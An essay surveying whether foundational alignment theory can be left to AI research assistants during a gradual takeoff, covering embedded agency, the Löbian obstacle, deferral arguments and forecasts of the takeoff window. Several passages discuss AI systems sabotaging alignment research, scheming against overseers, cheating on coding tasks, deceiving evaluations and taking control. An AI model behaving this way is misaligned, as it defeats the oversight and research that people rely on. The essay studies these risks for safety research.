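# Leaving foundational alignment theory to AI research assistants during a gradual takeoff

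## Foundational alignment theory, gradual takeoff and AI research assistants

*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes AI alignment as the technical work of designing, training, inspecting and testing highly capable AI systems so that they produce all of the outcomes their creators want and no others. Much of this work is experimental. Researchers train a model, test it, and change the training when a test reveals a fault. A smaller part is theoretical and deals with questions that no single test can settle, such as what it means for a machine to have a goal, or when a reasoner has good reason to trust a more intelligent one. This part, called agent foundations, is research into the basic theory of agents that reason, decide and trust successors while being part of the world they act in. An agent here is anything that takes in information and chooses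 actions to achieve a goal.

Researchers disagree about whether people need to develop foundational alignment theory themselves. Some expect AI systems to become good enough to develop it while people can still correct the systems' mistakes. Others doubt that anyone could recognise a correct answer without doing some of the work themselves first.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), setting out the agenda that gave the field its name. They call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they argue that good test results are not enough evidence of alignment. In one of their examples, a 2002 experiment, a program that improves designs by trial and selection had to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal.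 The program instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation of the board would never have shown this, because nobody would have thought to include those computers.

Soares and Fallenstein therefore want a formal understanding with two parts: an exact statement of the problem a system has to solve, and an explanation of why the system solves it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but people can work on stating the problem in advance, and most agent foundations research is an attempt to do so.

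### Three sample problems

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to show what older theory leaves out. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, through a screen and buttons, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, has no clear boundary with it, and is made of parts that it can damage or rearrange. The best mathematical models of rational action describe agents like Alexei. The purest is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. A real AI system runs on chips that are part of the world it acts on, so it is in Emmy's position.

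Naturalized induction is the problem of how Emmy should learn about a world that contains her. Ray Solomonoff had solved Alexei's version in 1964. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, writes the score of a predictor A in Solomonoff's setting as

$$SI(A) = \sum_{M} 2^{-\langle M \rangle} \, S_M(A)$$

where M runs over all the computer programs that might be producing the data, ⟨M⟩ is the length of program M in bits, and S_M(A) measures how well A predicts the output of M. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so simple explanations count for more. Solomonoff's ideal predictor starts with every program, crosses off those that the data contradict, and weighs the rest by simplicity.

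The method depends on the predictor being larger than the world. Soares considers a smaller predictor, limited to programs of bounded length that take at most t steps per turn. Running all of these programs takes the predictor more than t steps per turn, so it excludes every world that contains it and assigns zero probability to its own existence. The same problem appears in a small game he describes. An agent can take one prize from a box, or break the box open with a very heavy computation and take all ten, but a thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The agent's success depends on how much computation it does, and a theory that places this computation outside the world cannot account for that.

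Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tried the most direct repair, a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions by the same rules it uses for everything else. They tested it in about the simplest environment possible, which returns whatever action the agent has just taken. They proved that for some sequences of actions the predictor never becomes reliable, though a person would spot the pattern at once. A standard rescaling of the probabilities fixes this in every deterministic environment. They doubt that it also works in environments that involve chance, but leave the question open, and they do not know whether the agent would ever choose the sequences on which the predictor fails. An earlier construction from MIRI avoids the problem but assumes unlimited computing power. So progress is possible, and by 2025 it consisted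 of theorems about idealised agents.

Vingean reflection is the problem of trusting a successor smarter than oneself. It is named after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict what a smarter mind will do. Demski and Garrabrant give an everyday example. Before visiting a new city, you might plan your driving route but not your individual steps, because you trust your future self to manage them. An agent has to trust a smarter successor much more than that. It needs general grounds for this trust, because if it could work out beforehand everything the successor would do, the successor would not be smarter.

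An obvious ground would be that the successor reasons as the agent does, and that the agent's own reasoning is sound. In formal logic this leads to disaster. Write □P for "P is provable". Löb's theorem, from 1955, is

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

A system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can already prove P. Suppose an agent accepts that statement for every P because it wants to rely on whatever a successor with the same axioms proves. The agent can then prove that any plan is safe, and it can also prove that 1 = 0. Soares and Fallenstein call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Trusting without grounds doesn't solve the problem, because agents that trust their future selves this way can put off a task forever, each leaving it to the next. The solutions that Demski and Garrabrant knew of covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good-enough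 result and stop there.

Ontology identification is a problem about goals. An ontology is the set of basic things in a description of the world, such as atoms in one theory of physics and quantum fields in another. The article *Ontology identification* uses the goal of making as much diamond as possible, because diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. Their AI's model of the world marks each carbon atom with a 6, and the AI's goal is to increase the number of 6s bonded to four other 6s. If the AI then learns nuclear and quantum physics, atoms are no longer among the basic objects of its best theory, and it is unclear what the AI should count.

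A physicist would say that carbon was always a nucleus with six protons. When the article appeared, nobody had proposed a formula that would make a machine reach the same conclusion. If the designers allow only theories made of atoms, the simplest one that fits the evidence is a world of atoms containing a giant computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the AI's camera. The AI then tries to increase the amount of diamond in that imaginary outer world. The AI could ask its programmers what they meant, but it would first have to find "programmers" in the new theory. Somebody also has to make choices that physics doesn't settle, such as whether to count carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The goals people care about, such as human flourishing, are much less clearly defined than diamond.

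### Deconfusion

Soares and Fallenstein state each of these problems as a request for a definition or a method, rather than a theorem to prove. They ask how to formally define the induction problem for an agent inside its environment, and how to find the things a goal refers to within a new model of the world. MIRI uses the word "deconfusion" for the work of turning such a puzzle into a question clear enough to work on. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, explains it as becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident.

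Soares's main example of deconfusion is infinity. Eight plus infinity is still infinity, and a ten-year-old who asks what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides gets stuck. Soares thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were no better off. By the age of twenty he was not confused about it, though he was less talented than those mathematicians, because he could learn the coherent concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since worked out. Deconfusion is fairly easy to pass on once someone has done the slow work of producing it. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, guided by an intuition he could not write down in general form, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed their content in a few lines of mathematics.

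Soares and Fallenstein have an example closer to computing. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, don't follow necessarily from the ones before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution in which a machine lays out the tree of all possible moves and replies and works backwards from the ends. No computer can build the full tree, but Shannon's description made clear what a chess program was supposed to approximate, and people could judge practical shortcuts against it. Soares and Fallenstein want the same kind of foundation for intelligence in general.

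How much this would help with alignment is disputed. Rice and Manheim found that supporters had been vague about it and had used at least four different arguments, sometimes without separating them. The most modest is that the work is of some use. The deconfusion argument is that nobody can align advanced AI while still confused about what agents are, and that becoming less confused would help even if no exact theory ever came of it. Two stronger arguments require an exact theory. In one, the theory would let people build at least one advanced AI that they understand. In the other, it would let them predict any AI, however it is built, which is much harder. Soares is making the deconfusion argument when he writes that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle". That argument matters most for whether the work can wait, because an AI system that is excellent at solving well-posed problems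 might still need someone to pose them.

### Gradual and sudden takeoff

Takeoff is the rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The idea that this could happen very fast goes back at least to I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that a machine able to improve itself might start a feedback loop leading to an "intelligence explosion". In a sudden takeoff, the loop runs its course in perhaps days or weeks, with few if any systems between those too weak to help much with research and those nobody can control. In a gradual takeoff, AI ability rises through many intermediate stages, so useful but not yet overpowering systems exist for some time. A takeoff could have many stages and still last only a few years, which would be very quick by the standards of most technologies.

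The difference between a gradual and a sudden takeoff matters because an AI research assistant has to meet two conditions at once. It must be good enough at theory to contribute, and people must still be able to notice and undo its errors. In a sudden takeoff, there is almost no time when both conditions hold. By the time an AI can do the theory, the danger it was meant to reduce has already arrived, and people who waited for help have neither the help nor the theory. Only a gradual takeoff gives people capable assistants to work with before the danger peaks.

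In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that early smarter-than-human systems could take over the design of safer ones if people could trust the research enough. They chose for their agenda the topics they thought unsafe to hand over. The pace of the takeoff also depends partly on the companies involved. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

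### AI research assistants in December 2026

An AI research assistant is now usually a large language model that runs as an agent. A person gives it a goal in ordinary language, and it repeatedly writes code, runs an experiment, reads the output and decides what to try next, often with no human help until it reports back. Such agents also write mathematical proofs, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The companies that make them are among the heaviest users. Kahn reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each day of human work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and 79% of checks on training runs, but fail three quarters of the time at complex code for running finished models. These figures are for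 machine-learning engineering, where work can be tested by running a program, and agent foundations offers few tests of that kind.

Deferral means leaving foundational theory to be done later, mostly by AI systems, instead of having humans do it now. The main question is whether a gradual takeoff makes deferral a sound plan. If it does so only in part, the question becomes which parts of the theory humans must settle first to recognise a correct answer when an AI offers one. An AI might also sabotage the research, and Soares and Fallenstein thought that no AI problem could be safely delegated to a highly intelligent agent with incentives to deceive its programmers. This section mostly considers AI systems that do not sabotage the research.

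## The argument for leaving theory to later AI systems

The case for deferral has five premises and a conclusion.

1. There will be a window, meaning a period in which AI systems are good enough to do theory and humans can still correct mistakes.
2. The theory that AI systems can do in the window includes foundational theory.
3. Humans can tell good foundational theory from bad.
4. The window will offer enough time and labour for the work, and people will spend them on it.
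5. Nothing that people must do before the window depends on the theory.

Therefore, foundational theory can wait.

The argument needs all five premises. Premise 4 can fail even in a long window, for example if companies use their AI systems to build stronger ones and leave little computing power for theory. Premise 5 can fail even if every AI system in the window is a brilliant theorist, because engineers may need a theory of trust before they can safely build the first one. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and the five are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The premises are linked, since a longer window also gives AI systems more time to become good at theory, which raises the figure somewhat.

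The conclusion has a strong and a weak version. Strong deferral means doing no foundational theory now. Weak deferral means leaving most of it for later and doing now only the parts that the later work needs. A single exception to premise 5 is enough to refute strong deferral, but weak deferral can still be right if there are many exceptions, as long as people identify them in time. Most researchers who have argued for deferral hold the weak version or apply the argument to a single problem.

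### Tool AI and philosophy with a deadline

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, came close to the strong version in 2012, when he explained why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). He distinguished tools from agents. Google Maps is a tool in his sense because it works out a route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought highly capable AI could work the same way, and that such a tool might help people so much with the theory of safe agents that their earlier work on it would no longer matter.

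Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that building a safe tool would require much of the same theory. Karnofsky had sketched a program that works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the best score. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had explained how to build the parts that would understand the user's wishes, model the world, find good plans without trying them all, and explain the chosen plan. He thought explaining the plan was harder than it sounds. If you ask the chess computer Deep Blue why you should move your pawn, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. A program that instead picks explanations for their effects may give a false one because believing it leads the user to do what the program scores as good.

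Progress since 2012 has partly supported both men. Large language models now work out what a user wants from ordinary sentences, without anyone having first produced a formal theory of wishes. That fits Karnofsky's expectation that capable systems could come before the theory. But companies now often run these models as agents, so AI has not remained a tool that only makes suggestions.

Another objection in the same reply has held up better. Yudkowsky considered a "philosophical AI" that could start from people's confused ideas about decisions or ethics and arrive at correct ones. He thought building it would be as hard as the whole problem of safe AI, because anyone who had it could ask it which AI to build. Deep Blue's programmers did not know its exact moves, but they understood what it was doing in the abstract, so they had reason to trust its play. Nobody has that kind of understanding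 of anthropic reasoning, which is about what you can infer from the fact that you exist. Yudkowsky did not see how to write a program that would "knowably" solve an anthropic puzzle unless the programmer already had the solution.

Companies train language models instead of programming each step of their reasoning, so a model might well reach a correct answer in a way that nobody planned. But people would still not know that the answer was correct. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore less of a problem for premise 2 than for premise 3.

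In a comment on the reply, Karnofsky proposed having the AI print a plan without acting on it, questioning it about the plan's effects, and adjusting the program until the plan looked safe. Only then would people carry out the plan, by other means. He preferred this to working out a theory of safe AI in advance because people could learn from experiments. His example was a practical approximation of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI can only aim at features of its own sense data, and that nobody knew how to make it aim at anything in the outside world, which is close to the problem of ontology identification. If Yudkowsky was right, people needed at least some theory before they could begin Karnofsky's experiments.

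Nick Bostrom gave a more general argument about timing in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), under the phrase "philosophy with a deadline". According to *Superintelligence 29*, an online reading group's notes on the last chapter, he treats a discovery as making information arrive earlier than it otherwise would, so its value depends on how much the earlier arrival matters. For many questions in mathematics and philosophy, it matters little. Bostrom quotes a colleague's remark that a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't. Later people or machines will probably be better equipped to answer these questions.

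Bostrom did not extend this to AI safety, where he thought early answers matter a lot. Agent foundations is hard to place in his scheme because its questions look like the timeless ones, but if people need the answers at all, they need them before someone builds a superintelligence. Whether the questions can wait depends on whether AI systems will answer them before then. So Bostrom's reasoning supports deferring agent foundations only if the first four premises already hold, and it cannot establish them.

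### What MIRI thought could not be delegated

MIRI's 2014 agenda was an attempt to sort the problems that can wait from those that can't. Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that would be unsafe to hand over to machines, that people could make progress on at once, that few others were working on, and whose solutions would help with alignment more than with AI in general.

They give two reasons why a problem might be unsafe to hand over. One is that the AI may have a motive to do the work badly. For example, an AI that does not want people to correct it has a reason to do a bad job of designing AI systems that let people correct them. By contrast, an automated engineer with poor eyesight could still do good work on computer vision, since almost any agent benefits from seeing better.

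The other reason applies even to an honest AI. Soares and Fallenstein think it risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what the task is, and their example is probability. Bayes' rule tells an ideal reasoner how to revise its confidence in a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

People who know the rule can ask an AI for better and better approximations of a reasoner that follows it, and can compare each one with the ideal. People without probability theory could only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and they would have no standard for judging the AI's answer. This is the deconfusion argument applied to delegation, and it counts against premise 3.

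Not every topic on the agenda clearly passes MIRI's own test. Naturalized induction is about how an agent should learn about a world that contains it, and almost any agent benefits from better predictions. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that progress on their topics might help people design intelligent systems in general, but they answer that the theory might still not arrive in time. People might build a smarter-than-human system that uses a flawed method of reasoning about choices, because that method is good enough to make the system powerful.

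Soares and Fallenstein accepted weak deferral, since they were willing to leave some of the work to early smarter-than-human systems. They wanted researchers to focus on what people need to know to build a minimal reliable system with general intelligence. Supporters of automated alignment research now aim to build a very similar system. MIRI disagreed with them mainly about how much theory people need to build it.

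### Christiano's argument about successors

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, on the website Arbital, about how an agent can be willing to modify itself and still, with very high probability, keep the same goal. This is one of MIRI's central problems, and it is closely related to Vingean reflection, the problem of trusting a smarter successor. Christiano argued that an AI with human-level reasoning would handle the problem correctly, so people could delegate it to such an AI.

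His argument starts with an AI called A that shares our values. Let U be a number that measures how good an outcome is by those values. A also reasons as well as we do, in the sense that its estimate of any empirical or mathematical quantity is as good as ours. Now A considers whether to build a successor, B. In symbols, A should build B if

$$E_A[U \mid \text{A builds B}] > E_A[U \mid \text{A does not build B}]$$

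where E_A is A's estimate of the average value of U. Each side of the inequality is one more quantity to estimate. By assumption, A estimates such quantities as well as people do, so it will not predictably set the value of B too high or too low. If B also aims at U, A will correctly see that B's existence tends to be good. A will therefore give B the right weight when it decides what to do.

A never has to prove that B's reasoning is sound, so the argument avoids the Löbian obstacle, which arises when an agent accepts in advance that whatever it can prove is true. Christiano thinks a reasoner should treat its own judgements like those of a wise colleague, as strong evidence but open to revision if further evidence goes against them. He adds that people also trust themselves this way, because of their past record and without any axiom that they are right.

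A also needs no separate rule about being careful with successors, because the expected-value calculation already makes it cautious. Suppose a good successor would be worth 100 units and one with corrupted goals would do 10,000 units of harm. If A estimates a 1% chance of corruption, the expected value of building B is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −1, and A should refuse. If A can reduce the risk to 0.5%, the expected value rises to 49.5, and A should go ahead.

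The more serious worry is that a careful AI might have to refuse so many changes that reckless competitors overtake it. Christiano replies that an AI with human-level reasoning is also as good as people at assessing and improving reliability, so people can leave this problem to it too. Doing the work early might save some time, but he doubts it would save much. He thinks programmers can avoid the dangerous bugs, a narrow class that changes what a program aims at while leaving its behavior almost as intended. Earlier versions of the AI can also monitor later ones.

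He also expects few changes. Ten improvements of 30% each would multiply efficiency by more than 13, making the earlier design work obsolete. The number of changes matters because each one adds risk. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a hidden fault, ten changes would carry a total risk of about 1%, while ten thousand would make a fault almost certain.

The argument works given its assumptions, but they are strong. It assumes that A shares our values from the start, so somebody must already have aligned A. Premise 5 has to establish, among other things, that they did so without a theory of successors. The argument also takes U as given, so it doesn't help with ontology identification, the problem of saying what the goal refers to. And A has to be as good as people at every estimate, including estimates about successors. The AI research assistants of 2026 are much better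 at some kinds of work than at others, so a system could match people on average and still judge successors worse than they do.

Even if A meets every assumption, the argument establishes only that A will judge B as well as people would. If people are badly wrong about how a much smarter system will behave, A may be equally wrong. Soares and Fallenstein had already granted, in a footnote, that an agent that reasoned perfectly about the consequences of its knowledge would also reason well about successors. They still thought it prudent to check this case separately, because human reasoning is fallible and so much depends on the result. But matching human judgement is enough to justify deferral, because if A also works faster than we do, we gain nothing by answering the question ourselves.

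Christiano applied this reasoning to one problem and did not say that all theory could wait. He wanted to work on other parts of AI safety himself. He left open how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, and he was sceptical of the objection that people cannot outsource their standards of reasoning.

### The alignment MVP

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, extended the idea from single problems to the whole field. He borrowed the business term "minimum viable product" (MVP), which means the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. His MVP was an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas at once. People would then pick out the good ideas. Leike expected this to be easier than coming up with them,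 though the researcher John Wentworth and others disagree. Leike also recognized that a very similar system might speed up AI research in general more than it speeds up alignment research, which would use up the time that premise 4 requires.

OpenAI turned the idea into a programme the next year. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the plan of a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team would work out how to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years. Christiano supported this kind of work but kept to the weak version. He thought getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research directly. He favoured continuing human research partly because people who are good at alignment are more likely to know what to look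 for in an AI's work.

The most careful defence comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). For him an alignment MVP is an AI that safely does alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He compares two paths to an aligned superintelligence. On one, humans do all the research. On the other, they first build an alignment MVP and then continue with its help. His main claim is that building an alignment MVP is at least no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. Any aligned superintelligence could safely do alignment research at expert level, so it would itself count as an alignment MVP. If d(x) stands for the difficulty of building system x safely, then

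$$\min_{x \,\in\, \text{alignment MVPs}} d(x) \;\le\; \min_{x \,\in\, \text{aligned superintelligences}} d(x)$$

because the group on the left contains everything in the group on the right. So if people can build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they can also build an alignment MVP. The reverse does not follow, and it may be that only the path through the MVP is open to them.

The inequality is true almost by definition, so it gives deferral little support. The two sides could be equal. OpenAI acknowledged this possibility in its 2022 alignment plan, parts of which the blogger dmm reproduced. It warned that any model strong enough to be useful for alignment research might already be dangerous unless people had aligned it well. People would then get little help from AI when they most needed it.

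Carlsmith agrees that someone could hold this view, but he thinks an MVP is much easier to build. He expects superintelligence to bring difficulties of its own, and he thinks an MVP is much less likely to need the option of taking over the world. Building an AI helper first isn't always worth it, and he gives folding laundry as an example. It makes sense when the task is hard to do alone, the AI would help a lot, and building the AI is much easier than doing the task. He thinks alignment plausibly meets these conditions. That judgement is reasonable, but the inequality doesn't support it. It rests on a forecast about how difficulty grows with capability.

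The case for deferring alignment research in general may also not extend to foundational theory. An alignment MVP could be far easier to build than an aligned superintelligence and still need the same theory. Suppose the extra difficulty of superintelligence were all engineering, and even the MVP required a theory of trust. Carlsmith's comparison would hold, and his path might well be the better one, but people would have to develop the theory themselves before they could build the MVP.

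Carlsmith also thinks it likely that, for at least some time before any loss of control, somebody will have AI systems capable of expert alignment research. He reasons that an AI able to take control away from people could probably do this research too. It would eventually have to solve alignment for itself, since it would want its successors to share its goals. This makes premises 1 and 2 more plausible, but it does not establish how long the period would last. An AI capable of good research may also fail to produce it when people ask.

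Carlsmith doubts that anyone ever seriously planned for humans to do all the work. In the classic picture, people build a "seed AI" that keeps its goals while it improves itself, which already leaves much of the research to a machine. He thinks many opponents of automation object that people would first have to make more progress on alignment by themselves before relying on AI help. In his own version, humans could keep checking an alignment MVP's work as it appears and step in when they find a problem.

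Premise 5 concerns how much theory people must have before they start. Carlsmith approaches it through what he calls conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, not by experiment or formal proof, at the time they have to judge it. He assumes that building a safe superintelligence will take a good deal more of this research. But he is "cautiously optimistic" that people need no major conceptual advances for an alignment MVP, and that experimental work like today's will mostly be enough. He compares this to building an AI that can do physics, which would not necessarily require people to do much new physics.

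The comparison works best for a mature field such as physics, where researchers agree on a large body of good work that people can use to train and test an AI. Carlsmith observes that alignment is a young field with few examples of good research, few experts to give feedback, and continuing disagreement about which existing work is good. He accepts that building the first alignment MVP might require serious conceptual advances. If it requires more of them than people can make alone, they will need help from AI systems that fall short of an alignment MVP.

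## How much time and labour a gradual takeoff would give

Premises 1 and 4 both depend on the window between when AI systems become good enough to do theory and when people can no longer correct the systems' mistakes. Different causes determine when the window opens and when it closes, so a long takeoff doesn't guarantee a long window. Suppose six years pass between the first AI agents that do useful research and the first systems that nobody can correct. The window lasts four years if AI systems learn to do foundational theory after two years, but only six months if they learn it after five and a half.

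### The two ends of the window

The start of the window depends on what companies can train their models to do, and training works best where someone can easily check the results. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes software engineering ("SWE") projects that would take a person months or years and that AI systems have finished with little help. In one, Anthropic's Claude worked almost entirely alone to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Redwood Research tentatively estimated that by March 2026 public models could complete about half of the easily checked software tasks that take a person a month or more.

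Foundational theory has few quick tests of success, so AI may become skilled at it much later. In a 2026 note on automating alignment research, David Demitri Africa puts easy verification first among five properties that determine how quickly AI automates a research task. He also warns that progress may come in bursts, and that AI could suddenly become able to turn ideas into formal mathematics. The window would then open earlier and with little warning.

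Commercial incentives may delay the point at which AI systems can do foundational alignment research. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which discusses handing nearly all safety research and strategy to AI systems, recommends deliberate work on skills that companies may neglect, such as messy conceptual research, so that these skills arrive before more dangerous ones. Redwood Research is a little less sure than Carlsmith that an AI able to take control from people could do safety research, because a takeover might not require all the same skills.

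The two ends might also arrive almost together. In a field with little data, an AI may have to learn from a few examples as efficiently as the best human experts do. Such an AI could also study far more material than anyone can in a lifetime, and might become vastly superhuman in less than a month. Redwood Research tentatively thinks that AI systems won't need to learn this efficiently, because they can compensate with more data and other advantages. That is less reassuring for agent foundations, where more data is hard to find.

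The time for this research runs out when AI systems become too capable for people's safeguards or too fast for people to follow. Governments can delay this. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

People can also end this period without meaning to. *Types of Handoff to AIs* compares people who do this to a child king with a trusted Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour has to study the Vizier's thinking. A company in the king's position could overrule its AI systems at any time, but if its managers no longer understood the systems' decisions, they wouldn't know when to overrule them.

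### When alignment falls behind

Carlsmith worries that AI may automate research across the sciences too late to help with alignment. During an intelligence explosion, companies may gain most from automating the research that makes AI stronger, and leave fields such as biology until later. Much of the time for alignment research may be gone before anyone learns to get reliable work from AI in fields where there is no simple way to score the work.

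Companies might also develop models that can work in those fields in a more dangerous way, by training them on tasks with a clear numerical score until they became generally capable enough to do other work too. Carlsmith points out that this might require much more powerful systems, which are more likely to scheme, meaning to work secretly against the people who oversee them. There would then be little or no time to use AI assistants for this research before they became too dangerous to rely on.

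The alignment researcher Leo Gao has made a related argument about a chain of AI systems in which each one builds and aligns the next. He assumes for the sake of argument that current models are almost able to start this chain, though he thinks this is probably false. The first step would then be fairly easy, because current models mostly try to do what people ask. After that, each model has to make its successor both more capable and aligned, and Gao thinks progress on alignment is harder to verify than progress on capability.

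You could test whether a system is superintelligent by asking it to make a trillion dollars. Even cheating, for example by hacking a bank, would take enormous ability on that scale. Alignment has no similar test, because a deceptive system may behave just like an honest one, and the difference gets harder to detect as systems get smarter. Gao concludes that in a chain of models that each build the next, some model will be able to build its successor but not align it.

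The argument shows only that the chain could break. Each successor may be harder to verify than the last, but the models doing the verifying also improve. A model can also refuse to build a successor, as the careful AI in Christiano's argument would after comparing the expected values. The chain breaks if a model misjudges its successor, or if a company goes ahead anyway because a competitor is close behind. To reduce the danger, Gao suggests looking for properties that are stricter than alignment but easier to check. Developers could then use extra computing power to meet the stricter standard.

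One reply is that the same evaluation problems slow down research on AI capabilities. Carlsmith notes that models already cheat on the kind of coding tasks this research depends on. If a company asks a model for a plan to build more advanced AI, the model may offer one that appeals to the company's mistaken beliefs but doesn't work. Gao also accepts that people can't measure capabilities perfectly, since models can do well on tests without having the abilities the tests are meant to measure. If such problems delay stronger AI, there is more time for alignment research before it arrives. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve these problems, and some of the solutions should work for alignment research too.

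Evaluation problems probably make the takeoff longer, but they may delay foundational theory even more than they delay stronger AI. Capabilities researchers have many clear numerical measures, such as how well a model predicts text, while foundational theorists have almost none. A company can also repeat a training run ruined by cheating, but it may not get a second attempt if cheating leaves a flaw in the case that a powerful system is safe.

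### Why more copies may not help

How long the window has to be depends partly on how much of the work can be done in parallel. A larger team finishes independent tasks sooner, but in a serial chain each step needs the result of the step before. For example, nobody could have found the failures that Wyeth and Hutter found in a self-predicting AIXI before someone had defined such an agent.

Soares suspects that alignment needs a lot of serial time because alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new researcher with the vision to lead pursues a new direction. He sees no synergy between Yudkowsky's research and Christiano's, and he thinks Wentworth's arrival did not speed up either of them much. Good support might double such a leader's speed.

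In Soares's toy model, every leader's approach would succeed after thirty years of study, so a hundred leaders would take as long as one. He accepts that real approaches take different amounts of time and that adding people helps somewhat, because one of them may be pursuing a quicker approach. But he also suspects that some approaches occur only to people who grew up with the results of earlier failures, and work on those approaches can't start until the failures have happened.

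His evidence comes from one small, young field and from his own failed attempts to get researchers to stack, and he allows that others might succeed. AI systems may also find it easier than people to pursue a single approach, because a thousand copies of one model have the same intuitions, although they may also all overlook the same alternative. They can also think faster than people, which shortens a serial chain even when adding workers doesn't. At ten times human speed, the thirty years in the toy model become three.

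An example with made-up numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a theory needs 200 researcher-years of work, 10 of which form a serial chain. Human researchers would need at least ten years, however many of them there were. Now suppose a developer assigns a thousand AI copies to the theory, each working at ten times human speed. The parallel part takes

$$\frac{190}{1000 \times 10} = 0.019 \text{ years}$$

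or about a week, and the chain takes 10/10 = 1 year.

Suppose next that one of the ten years in the chain is human judgement at human speed, such as deciding whether a proposed definition of trust captures what people meant by the word. The AI systems do the other nine years of the chain in 0.9 years, so the total is now 1.9 years. If c is the length of the chain in years of human work, h is the part that humans must do and s is the speed of the AI systems, then the chain takes

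$$T = h + \frac{c - h}{s}$$

The formula doesn't include the number of copies. Running a million copies instead of a thousand would shorten only the parallel part of the work, by about a week. Faster AI systems would help, but much less when humans do part of the chain.

| Speed of AI systems, compared with humans | Years for the chain with no human part | Years for the chain with one year of human judgement |
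|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| 20 times | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| 100 times | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| 500 times | 0.02 | 1.02 |

Raising the speed from 10 to 500 times makes the fully automated chain fifty times shorter. When the chain includes the year of human work, the same change shortens the total by less than half, and it stays above one year at any speed.

This applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the gains from speeding up the rest. Redwood Research uses it to argue against waiting for more capable AI systems just because they would work faster. People will need at least a few months to work out how to hand over safely, so it matters little whether the AI systems then work 20 or 500 times faster than people.

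A developer could save the human year by letting AI systems make those judgements too. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that people slow the work down if they check everything, but may hand AI systems the power to take over if they stop. So a developer who stops checking to save time may close the window early. The window stays open only if people can still find and undo mistakes in work they didn't review at the time.

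### Estimates of the window's length

Forecasts of the takeoff give a rough idea of how long the window might be. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the takeoff into three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all the coding at a leading AI company. In the second, it improves until it matches the best human researchers in research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. In the third, it improves itself until it is far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

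Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gives a 30% chance that AI gets from fully automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60% chance that it takes less than three years. If AI becomes skilled at foundational theory when it acquires research taste, and not when it automates coding, AI assistants would have only part of that time to work on the theory. In some runs of the model, the last stage takes only months, while in others progress stalls until more computing power becomes available. The forecasters say many of the model's inputs are intuitive guesses.

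METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, published a simpler model with deliberately conservative assumptions (METR, 2026). Its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. In most runs, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Even under these assumptions, there would be only two or three years between nearly full automation and that increase in output.

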